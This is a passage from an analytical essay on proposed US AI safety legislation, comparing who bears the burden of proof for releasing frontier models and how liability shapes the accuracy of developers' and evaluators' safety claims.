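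Suppose the developer in the poison-gas example has its 3,000 attempts with no harmful answer, and everyone agrees that the service can tolerate at most one harmful answer per million requests. The attempts support an upper bound of only 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful answers. Nobody has shown either that the model is dangerous or that it meets the standard.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | Likely result after 3,000 clean attempts |
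|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release | No approval yet, because the model might still miss the standard |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company test the model against government standards | More tests, perhaps the 3 million attempts that the standard calls for |
| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department has to persuade a court that the model poses a risk | Release, because the government has no evidence of danger |

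The evidence is the same in each row, but "not shown to be dangerous" leads to refusal under the first bill, further work under the second and release under Anthropic's draft. The revised FRONTIER Act, the third bill before Congress, is harder to classify because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models.

The burden of proof also affects what a company wants to know and say. If the company needs approval, it has a reason to run the missing tests, but also to describe the results as favourably as it can. If the government has to prove danger, the company has less reason to overclaim, since it doesn't have to prove anything. But each test it runs might produce evidence against it, so it could be better off testing less and truthfully reporting "no evidence of danger".

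Anthropic's draft would limit this by requiring outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves. He cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The court would also decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

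The best argument for making the government go to court is that an official who may refuse approval because of remaining doubt can refuse any model, including one from a company the administration dislikes. Some doubt always remains, because no finite number of tests can show that a model will never give a harmful answer. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, which makes the worry understandable. A numerical standard would address much of this worry, because a developer that met the standard could hold the official to it.

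How much the government would have to prove depends on what "risk" means. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. With good evidence of a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the government would lose if it had claimed that the model will cause a catastrophe, but would win if it had claimed only a material risk of one. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain harms, and an imminent one as "present or impending". A judge would still have to decide how small a chance can be material, because the definitions give no number.

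That July text also refers to models "verified" by licensed organisations, but it doesn't use the word as engineers do. Its standard is whether mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer would call that a judgement about a release, not verification. A reader who heard that a model was "federally verified" could easily think that someone had proved it safe.

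The licensing rules gave evaluators their own reason to choose words carefully. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the required level, unless it could show that its report had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had failed to make. This would discourage evaluators from approving models without proper scrutiny. It might also encourage them to list every weakness they could think of, though a list without adequate corrections would not protect them.

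Positions on legislation were still changing at the end of the year. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In November the company's chief executive proposed an outline for stronger legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies.

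### Whether liability makes claims more accurate

Supporters of penalties for false statements expect the penalties to discourage overclaiming. A marketing department gains from saying "our safeguards are proven", and has little reason to hold back if the company isn't punished when the claim turns out to be wrong. With a penalty, somebody in the company has to ask what the evidence is before the claim is published. Critics expect lawyers to also remove useful statements that could turn out to be wrong, such as "at most 1 in 1,000, for requests like those we tested", and leave only statements that are too vague to be false, such as "no system is perfectly safe".

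Anthropic's documents from 2026 offer a rough comparison. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had "not yet" met the threshold for automated research, but in its November share prospectus it acknowledged that it had. A company that offers shares to the American public is liable to investors for material errors and omissions in its registration statement, even innocent ones. So Anthropic was most forthcoming about the threshold in the document with the strictest liability.

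But this is weak evidence that liability caused the candour. By November, Anthropic's research may have sped up further, and METR had published its own finding. The prospectus also took expected future models into account. And companies selling shares have a reason to over-warn, because investors can't accuse them of hiding a risk they have disclosed.

Corporate reports have long contained this kind of defensive writing. In the United States, liability led listed companies to describe many risks in their annual reports without making it easy to tell which ones mattered. The securities regulator changed its rules in 2020 because these sections had become so long and generic. Companies must now add a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages, and put risks that could apply to any business under a separate heading.

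There is less evidence that SB 53 has made AI developers vaguer. Before the law existed, OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" security risks, without naming the attackers it had in mind. Companies already had commercial reasons to avoid statements that were frightening or could be checked, and a possible fine of $1 million adds little to those reasons. A fine of that size is also unlikely to deter much overclaiming on its own. The FTC's inquiry and the state lawsuits may influence wording more, because they could lead to court orders, damages and testimony from executives, but they are too recent for their effect to be visible.

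The form of the duty probably matters more than the size of the penalty. A ban on misleading statements can't stop a developer from saying very little, so a legislature that wants informative claims has to specify what they must contain. For a test like the 3,000 attempts, it could require developers to report the number of attempts, how many succeeded, the bound this supports, the standard the developer had set beforehand, and who set it. The good-faith exemption would then protect a developer whose careful estimate turned out to be wrong. SB 53 currently requires developers to list every language a model supports, but only to provide "summaries" of their risk assessment results.
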